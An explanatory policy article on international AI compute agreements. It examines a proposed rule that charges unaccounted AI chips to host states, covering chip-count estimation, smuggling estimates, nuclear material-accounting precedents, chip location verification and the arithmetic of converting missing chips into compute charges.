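# Charging covert AI compute to host states in international compute agreements

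## Compute agreements and the problem of missing chips

An international compute agreement is a treaty under which states limit how much computing power, or "compute", anyone may use to build artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" also means the amount of calculation a project uses. Researchers have drafted several such agreements. Each needs a list of the world's AI chips, and that list will be incomplete when the agreement takes effect. Some of the missing chips will be in hidden buildings, and others will be in resellers' warehouses or scrapyards.

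Charging covert compute to host states is one way to handle the gaps. The parties estimate how many chips are missing, assume that those chips run continuously, and charge the resulting compute to the state where they presume the chips are located. Like a tax assessment, the charge stands unless the state can disprove it. No treaty contains such a rule.

### Why the proposals limit compute

Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and cool, while software and ideas can cross borders in seconds. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of chips. A set of 16 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip usually used as a yardstick, cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI system can do, but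 nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit the amount of calculation as a stand-in.

The supply chain for these chips is very narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the verification measures in eight proposed agreements, identifies the bottlenecks. ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips need. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore track each new chip from the production line to the building where it ends up, and in the worst case governments could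 halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that control over new chips is feasible today. Existing chips are harder to control because they left the factory before anyone was counting them for a treaty.

The stand-in also becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. A hidden cluster that is too small to matter now may therefore matter in a few years, even if no chips are added.

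### Units and terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Total compute is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues count both the raw number of operations in whatever format the project used and the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format. They use the higher figure, so a developer gains little by switching formats.

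A stock of AI chips can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. One H100 performs 990 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format, so a chip twice as fast in that format counts as two. The total FLOP a stock of chips performs also depends on how long it runs. Sixteen H100s, working in a faster 8-bit format at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

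A declared site is a facility that a state has reported to the verifier and opened to inspection. The verifier may be an international body or the rival state. Unaccounted hardware is chips that are known or estimated to exist but whose location and condition no verifier has confirmed. Dark compute is all the compute those chips could supply, whatever the reason they are unaccounted for. Covert compute is the part of dark compute that comes from hardware someone hides on purpose. A verifier can estimate dark compute from sales and inspection records, but those records don't show how much of it is covert, because that depends on what people intend and do out of sight.

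### A halt and a slow climb

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until the danger has passed, which could take decades. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ceiling is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the leading edge in mid-2025, took about three times as much compute.

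Article V gives each party 120 days to find every set of connected or co-located chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into declared sites, and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. The party must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Smaller sets may stay where they are, on the reasoning that 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level and that very few private individuals own that many.

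Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They admit that their own limit of 16 chips is well within that difficult range. They also predict that each of the two powers will assume the other is hiding chips, and that this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement.

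*AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out a different bargain called Plan A. The group is best known for an earlier scenario, "AI 2027". Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the new scenario in July 2026 and called it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

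*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the agreement works. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the countries trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. They then move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. AI keeps improving under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

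The planners expect to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They assume the worst case for the other 1.5 per cent, in which a rival has hidden them and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They forecast that such a project would need more than a decade to succeed, which is one reason they want the agreement to achieve its purpose within that time.

MIRI's team wants to shrink the number of unmonitored chips, since in their view the danger comes from the absolute number, however small a share of the total. Plan A accepts that some chips will remain unmonitored and sets its timetable according to that remainder. In both designs, missing chips burden everybody, as extra danger or as a deadline, while the state where the chips are located bears no particular burden until somebody catches it.

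### The rule in four steps

The rule would put a price on the remainder and send the bill to one state. It has four steps:

1. The verifier estimates how many AI chips exist and subtracts those that it has confirmed at declared sites or confirmed as destroyed. The difference is the unaccounted hardware.
2. The parties presume that this hardware has run without pause since a verifier last checked it. This continuous-use presumption turns a number of chips into an amount of dark compute.
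3. They enter that amount as a charge against the host state, meaning the state on whose territory the hardware is, or on whose territory they presume it to be.
4. The charge carries consequences for the host state until that state produces the chips or proves that they no longer work. It might, for example, reduce the state's allowance, which is the compute that the agreement permits it to use.

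A shared record, the liability ledger, would hold each state's charges, corrections and remaining balance.

Suppose that dealers delivered 100,000 H100s to a country and inspectors can find only 99,000. Running at full speed for a year, the other 1,000 could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 31 times the level at which MIRI's draft bans a training run. This is an upper bound, since no cluster runs at peak speed all year. Even if the country's officials know that half of the missing chips burned out, the country would carry the full charge until they could show inspectors the remains.

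An agreement could ignore missing chips and count only the declared ones. This would avoid many arguments between the parties, and it is a sensible simplification for some purposes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors could detect banned research, assumes that verifiers have already located the vast majority of chips and that any secret data centres are small. It then examines what inspectors could learn from the monitored clusters, which a violator with little hardware of its own would be tempted to use as well. Scher and colleagues reject the argument that missing chips can be ignored because new production will soon far outnumber the old stock. They seem right, since growth in the declared clusters does not make a hidden one harmless. Ignoring missing chips also rewards concealment, because a state that hides chips keeps its full allowance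 and has the hidden chips as well.

The more familiar approach is to punish only proven violations, which requires the verifier to find the hidden facility, or at least strong evidence of it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that the search for hidden capacity becomes intractable as smaller facilities become dangerous, and that it fails before controls on factories or declared sites do. Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", as quoted by a reader in *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A rule that requires unambiguous evidence would leave that diversion unpunished.

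Under the four-step rule, the verifier needs to show only that chips are missing, and the state has to explain where they went. This shift in the burden of proof is the rule's whole attraction and also its main drawback. A state may be charged for chips that broke, that smugglers took across the border, or that never existed except in a faulty estimate. Whether that is tolerable depends on how accurate the estimates are and how easily an honest government can get such charges removed.

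### Origins of the rule

The rule has no known author. Its parts are older than the whole, and they come from several places.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a treaty that makes states answerable for the chips on their soil. Each state reports the existence, location and identifiers of its most advanced AI chips, and verifiers check that not many such chips are in use at undeclared sites. The US government later counted compute by country in an export rule of January 2025, which it has since withdrawn. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), the rule let each country in a large middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice that if it aligned its own controls with Washington's. The cap applied to chips on import,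 regardless of how their owners later used them, which makes it a crude precursor of the charge to host states, which is also based on capacity and requires no proof of use.

Subtraction comes from compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes for single data centres. The operator adds up all the uses that it has declared and inspectors have verified, subtracts the total from everything the chips could have done, and shows that too little is left for a forbidden training run. Anything the operator cannot explain counts as a possible violation. One known flaw is that chips often repeat operations to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the hardware performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The four-step rule would extend this subtraction from chips in a building that inspectors can enter to chips that nobody can find.

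The nearest precursor of the continuous-use presumption is a clause in Article V of MIRI's draft, which counts broken, defective or surplus chips as functional until the coalition's technical body has certified their destruction. Any doubt about a chip's condition therefore counts against the party that holds it. However, Article V does not presume that these chips are in use, convert them into FLOP or count them against a state's allowance. Article II of the draft adds a presumption about motive, which requires the parties to assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence.

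Plan A assumes the worst case about the missing chips, though only as a planning assumption. It considers how long a rival with those chips would need and adjusts the timetable accordingly. If an earlier statement of the full rule exists, it is most likely in the scenario's supplements on covert projects, verification and the possible decline of the deal, which contain the details of implementation.

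Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, has since co-written a scheme that treats unused chips in the opposite way. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies slow down by moving compute from research on more capable systems to other uses. Each company would log every job in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), sort the jobs by purpose and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. It would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work. In one example disclosure the idle share is 7 per cent, all of which the continuous-use presumption would count as work done. The two approaches are compatible because an auditor can inspect a company's idle racks but not missing ones. Dean and Larsen list compute that a company uses outside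 its own books among the most troubling ways to cheat. Their remedy is to make companies legally liable for false reports, and the logging, disclosure and audit procedure charges nothing to states.

Other designs deal with missing chips through more searching. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* relies on a thorough first round-up of chips, on whistleblowers and on challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would place inspectors inside laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten list measures from eight proposals, ranging from satellite surveillance to monitoring researchers' employment, and none is a charge for missing chips. However, their study excluded institutions and penalties,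 so this absence is limited evidence that the charge is new. The four-step rule is best understood as a new combination of borrowed parts, for which the people who devised the parts are not responsible.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Both designs need the United States and China to consent. The two governments are talking about AI, but their announced agreements include no limit on compute and no joint register of chips.

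At a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI. Its stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

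On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue, saying that the two sides expect to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. There is no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work.

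Scher and colleagues envisage reaching their proposed agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. An incident channel could count as a very early step, but it gives neither side the right to ask where the other's chips are, let alone to send inspectors.

The US and China are still competing over chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy under licence because it is trying to build its own supply. That would make any future count of missing chips harder, since Nvidia's customer records will not list Chinese-designed chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects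 them to discuss import duties and the future of a tariff truce.

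## Estimating how many chips are missing

The verifier starts with a subtraction that the state facing the charge can check:

*chips produced − chips verified in place − chips verified as destroyed = chips unaccounted for*

"Chips produced" means every AI chip that left a factory before the date of the count. "Verified in place" covers chips that inspectors have matched to a registered site and kept under monitoring since. "Verified as destroyed" covers chips whose remains inspectors have examined. The remainder includes all other chips, whatever happened to them. For a single country, the verifier also adds imports and subtracts exports.

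This equation is ordinary stocktaking, and no draft agreement contains it. It most closely resembles the accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to plutonium and uranium.

### How the errors add up

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the verifier has these figures:

| Term | Estimate | Error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20,000,000 | 1,000,000 (5 per cent) |
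| Verified in place | 18,500,000 | 18,500 (0.1 per cent) |
| Verified as destroyed | 500,000 | 50,000 (10 per cent) |
| Unaccounted for | 1,000,000 | about 1,001,000 |

The verifier combines independent errors by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. By this calculation, the estimate of a million missing chips is uncertain by about a million, so the real number could easily be close to zero or close to two million.

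Nearly all of that doubt comes from the production figure, because a 5 per cent error in 20 million is as large as the whole remainder. Even a perfect count of the declared chips would reduce the combined error by fewer than 200 chips. If the factories opened their ledgers and the production error fell to 0.1 per cent, the combined error would drop to about 57,000. Most of that error would come from the scrap, which inspectors in this example have sometimes weighed instead of counted.

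The squaring method fails when the errors are correlated. If the verifier takes both production and declared stocks from one company's books, a batch left out of those books is missing from both figures, so comparing them shows no gap.

Unrecorded breakage adds to the remainder even when nobody has hidden any chips. If 2 per cent of the 20 million chips failed every year and their owners threw them away, the remainder would grow by 400,000 chips a year. Better measurement can't remove those chips from the balance, so owners would have to keep their dead hardware until an inspector had seen it.

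### Today's public figures

Outsiders don't have the factories' records, so they infer production from company accounts. In *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from the company's revenue from AI computing. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a volume the company disclosed, and for Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It leaves out Nvidia's gaming chips, although some AI developers use them. The Huawei method is the least satisfactory, and it covers hardware that will matter more as China builds up its own supply.

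Koopmanschap and Barten take a world total of 20.2 million chips from Epoch AI's data. The unit is probably H100-equivalents rather than chips, because the figure is close to Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this, leaving something like a million unaccounted for.

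Knowing who owns chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which was not meant to be complete, covers sites that house only 15 per cent of the world's stock of chips. A treaty body would have to locate the other 85 per cent before it could record any of them as verified.

These totals can change abruptly. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 15 April the group removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of its total, because it had not correctly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other". The error was as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of all missing chips. A treaty body that made the same mistake would have charged some state for about a million chips that did not exist.

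The balance works better on a single company with good import records. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia's staff catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The remaining 50,000, more than a third of the imports, amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most appear to be newer and faster models.

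Nobody has publicly established where those chips are. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia is still investigating (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A prosecutor would need to know what happened to the chips, but the chip balance requires only the number missing, which is 50,000.

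Large gaps can also have a mundane explanation. According to Crawford (2026), in the personal blog post *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Reuters has reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. An H200 has the same raw speed as an H100, so the stockpile would come to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. All of them would be unaccounted for until an inspector visited the warehouses.

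### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA has balanced this kind of account since the 1970s. A plant that handles nuclear material calculates its book inventory by adding receipts and production to its opening stock and subtracting shipments and other removals. At intervals the operator measures all the material on the site to get the physical inventory, and inspectors check the measurements. The book inventory minus the physical inventory is "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

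At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, MUF is almost never exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some of the material sticks to the pipes. The agency therefore tests whether MUF is larger than measurement error can explain. It calculates the standard deviation of MUF, σ, from the known errors of the instruments. If it sets the alarm at 1.65σ, chance alone will trigger a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The plant would have to lose about 3.3σ of material before the alarm had a 95 per cent chance of going off.

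At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, σ is 80 kg and 3.3σ is 264 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb. An annual balance could therefore fail to reveal the loss of enough plutonium for about 30 bombs, which is why the agency also relies on seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

The same test applies to the example in the table. With an error of about a million chips, the alarm threshold would be 1.65 million, so the million missing chips would not trigger it. With open factory ledgers, the threshold would be about 94,000, and the gap would be more than ten times that, too large to attribute to measurement error.

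Counting chips should be easier than measuring plutonium in solution, because chips are separate objects and manufacturers can give each one a serial number. IAEA inspectors already count fuel assemblies and check their identities at ordinary power reactors. The agency's sampling methods also apply to chips. If 100 of the 10,000 chips registered at a site were dummies, inspectors who tested 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten were dummies, they would have to test about 2,600 for the same chance.

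Establishing the opening inventory is much harder. The IAEA can follow a new plant from its first delivery, whereas a chip treaty would begin with millions of chips already spread among their buyers. Nuclear inspectors faced a version of this problem in 1992, when North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign. IAEA laboratories found signs of several campaigns in the samples, because plutonium carries chemical and isotopic evidence of how and when it was made. Inspectors can't learn anything about a factory's other chips by examining one of them, so they have to rely on paperwork.

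The errors also differ in kind, because calibration can correct a laboratory scale but not a reseller's false customs form. Honest owners also break and lose chips, so the remainder would be well above zero even if nobody hid any. A statistically significant gap would therefore show that chips are absent from the verified stock, but not that anybody hid them. The IAEA treats an unexplained MUF as a reason to investigate. The four-step rule would impose a charge immediately, so it needs a more reliable production figure than any outsider has today.

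### Smuggled chips

Most of the evidence about chips missing from the records concerns Nvidia hardware smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. The trade is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to senators that smugglers are getting Nvidia-powered machines into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

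Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent confidence range). The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The researchers estimated the number in two ways and ran thousands of simulations with varying assumptions.

One model, from Epoch AI, tracks chips diverted from the legal trade, using a database of indictments and press investigations that contains about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two cases, Megaspeed and a scheme in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.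 Its median estimate is about 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The other model multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

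The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts it at about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It based the central figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate is very sensitive to this share. If 100,000 smuggled chips are detected, the total is a million at a detection rate of 10 per cent but only 125,000 at 80 per cent. The combined range also makes the estimate look somewhat more precise than it is, because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two models, which, as it points out, narrows the range and raises the median.

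Other estimates look similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took part of its grey-market model from the same work.

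The estimate also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's median for the two years is 466,000 physical chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers switched to faster models in 2025. A verifier would have to keep a separate balance for each model and convert to H100-equivalents at the end. Otherwise a state that was missing its newest chips could present the same number of old ones and appear to have closed the gap.

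Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, searched government, trade and corporate records for the routes. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts that went through companies without the usual credentials. Separately, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Kondi also examined Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. The documented quantities are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate, and Kondi thinks they almost certainly understate the trade.

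National trade statistics suggest much larger flows. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The IAEA similarly compares the sender's and receiver's reports of a nuclear shipment. The $3.2 billion discrepancy is worth investigating, but it is a poor measure of how many chips are missing, since customs categories don't separate AI servers neatly from other machines and countries often record the same trade differently.

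Smuggled chips do not necessarily count as missing under the treaty. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that are under US export controls, and some of the smuggled chips probably run in ordinary commercial data centres. If China declared them and let inspectors in, they would count as verified, however they had arrived. The smuggling figures are better evidence of how badly sellers' records can misstate where chips are than of how many are missing. Until China declared the smuggled chips, a balance based on those records would show too many chips in Malaysia and too few in China.

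### Plan A's 98.5 per cent

Plan A leaves 1.5 per cent of existing chips untraced, which would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents out of a world stock of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone is more than twice that.

The two estimates describe different circumstances. Epoch AI counts chips that left legal channels while Washington was trying to stop them and Beijing had little reason to help. Plan A assumes that both governments want a deal and that auditors can use the manufacturers' customer records. Most AI hardware is also hard to overlook. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

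Even so, 98.5 per cent looks optimistic as a basis for charging anybody. Customer records are most useful for tracing chips sold to honest buyers. When a front company buys the chips, the records identify only that company, and the chips a hostile government would want to hide are the ones most likely to have been bought this way. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty" about the modelling.

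A fixed percentage also represents more chips as the world's stock grows. Plan A's deal takes effect in 2029. If the stock were five times larger by then, 1.5 per cent of it would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

### Tools that shrink the gap

Sales records are the cheapest place to begin, but their main defect is that they end before the chip reaches its user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and that smugglers can step in at each sale. CNAS proposes that companies notify the US government of every export, re-export and change of ownership. That would extend the records, but someone would still have to check them against the hardware. Smugglers have labelled shipments of AI servers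 as tea and toys. One order of 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI lists those chips as smuggled.

Monitoring the factories would improve the production figure, which was by far the largest source of error in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, so inspectors at the known ones could count every new chip. The chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers also keep separate records, which a verifier could check against each other. For hardware made before the treaty, those companies could share their old records. This would probably improve the accuracy of the balance more than any other single measure, but it would not show inspectors where any of the old chips are.

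Searching for hidden buildings is much less promising. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container. A million missing H100-equivalents could fill 100 sites that are usually detectable by satellite, or 10,000 containers that are too small to detect this way. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden if their owners actively conceal them.

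*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than searching for data centres. Inspectors would locate each chip once, then monitor it continuously with cameras or on-chip security features. Another reason to track chips is that new training methods allow many scattered data centres to work as one, so no single site has to be large.

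Physical inspection gives the strongest evidence that a chip is where its owner says it is, if the owner can't prepare for it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require safeguards against the diversion of exported AI chips, and "periodic" on-site inventories are one option. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that predictable visits give the owner time to move incriminating hardware. An owner who knows the date could also borrow chips from another site to fill empty racks. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting several sites on the same day and comparing serial numbers.

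Location verification would check chips between visits. Tavenner describes CSET's comparison of five methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspection and one form of geolocation, which relies on "pings", met CSET's requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

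A ping is a signal that travels from the chip to a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make a distant chip seem near without extracting the secret key that identifies it and letting another machine answer in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this the main security problem.

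The technology seems close to ready. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap, and recommended combining it with a central chip registry. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Huang has since testified that Nvidia has deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

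These tools were designed for export controls, which require less than a treaty would. CNAS wants owners abroad to prove that their chips are not in China, but the chip balance requires knowing where each chip is. A quick reply to a server in Singapore doesn't show which side of the Malaysian border the chip is on. China would also have to put comparable features on its own chips and let foreigners check them.

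Pings also work only while a chip responds. A chip that stops responding may have burned out, or its owner may have unplugged it for maintenance or moved it to a bunker. The verifier knows only when and where it last responded, and the continuous-use presumption would treat it as in use from that time on.

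## Turning missing chips into a compute charge

To convert a number of missing chips into an amount of compute, the verifier multiplies it by a speed and a time:

*charge = number of chips × peak speed × assumed utilisation × time since last verification*

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can perform, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak it reaches while running. The formula adapts a standard method, though no draft agreement contains it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to estimate a model's training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters, the values it learns. The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers accept a hardware-based estimate, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The closest published formula is in *Near-Term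 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the number of seconds they were active.

An auditor can look up active seconds in a company's logs, but nobody has logs for a missing chip. Under the continuous-use presumption, the charge formula instead counts all the time since a verifier last confirmed where the chip was as active.

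### State A

Suppose State A has been missing 20,000 H100-equivalents for a year. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (990 trillion, rounded up), and a year has about 31.5 million seconds. At full utilisation the charge is 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷, or about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation it is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still 250 times the level at which MIRI's draft bans a training run. At that rate, the chips would reach the banned level in about 35 hours.

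The count of 20,000 is only an estimate. If its range were as wide in proportion as Epoch AI's for smuggled chips, it would run from about 9,000 to 48,000. The charges for one year would then be:

| Missing H100-equivalents | Charge at 40 per cent utilisation (FLOP) | Charge at full utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (low) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 20,000 (median) | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
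| 48,000 (high) | 6.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

The largest charge is more than 13 times the smallest, although every figure in the table describes the same country in the same year.

### Median or upper bound

State A's government wants a low count and its rivals want a high one, though the same rule will apply to them. With the median, the true number is as likely to be above the estimate as below it. If State A is really missing 48,000 chips, the ledger would then leave out more compute than it recorded. Using the upper bound guards against this and gives State A a reason to open its records, because better evidence would narrow the range and bring the upper bound down.

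Adding up upper bounds overstates the total across states, however. Ten states with the same estimate as State A, each charged at the upper bound, would be charged for 480,000 chips in total. But it is very unlikely that all ten estimates are far too low at once. If the errors are independent and follow the usual skewed (lognormal) curve, the true total would exceed about 300,000 only one time in twenty. The verifier would almost certainly be charging for at least 180,000 chips that do not exist. Adding up medians slightly understates the total. They sum to 200,000, while the average total would be about 230,000, because each range stretches further above the median than below it.

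Cautious estimates also compound when the terms are multiplied together. An upper-bound chip count at full utilisation gives State A a charge six times as large as a median count at 40 per cent utilisation. If the parties want a safety margin, they would do better to use realistic figures throughout and apply one agreed margin at the end, where everyone can see its size.

### Speed and utilisation

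A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in the 16-bit format used to define the H100-equivalent, so counting 8-bit operations would roughly double State A's charge. Nobody knows which format a hidden project uses. The simplest solution is to calculate the charge in the same format as the agreement's limits, so that the two are comparable.

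The manufacturer's specifications may also be wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that a chip vendor could collude with the inspected party, especially if both are in the same country. Understating a chip's speed would lower the charge. The paper suggests comparing the chip with known ones or, for more precision, stripping it layer by layer and scanning its design. If the chip is missing, inspectors can examine another of the same model.

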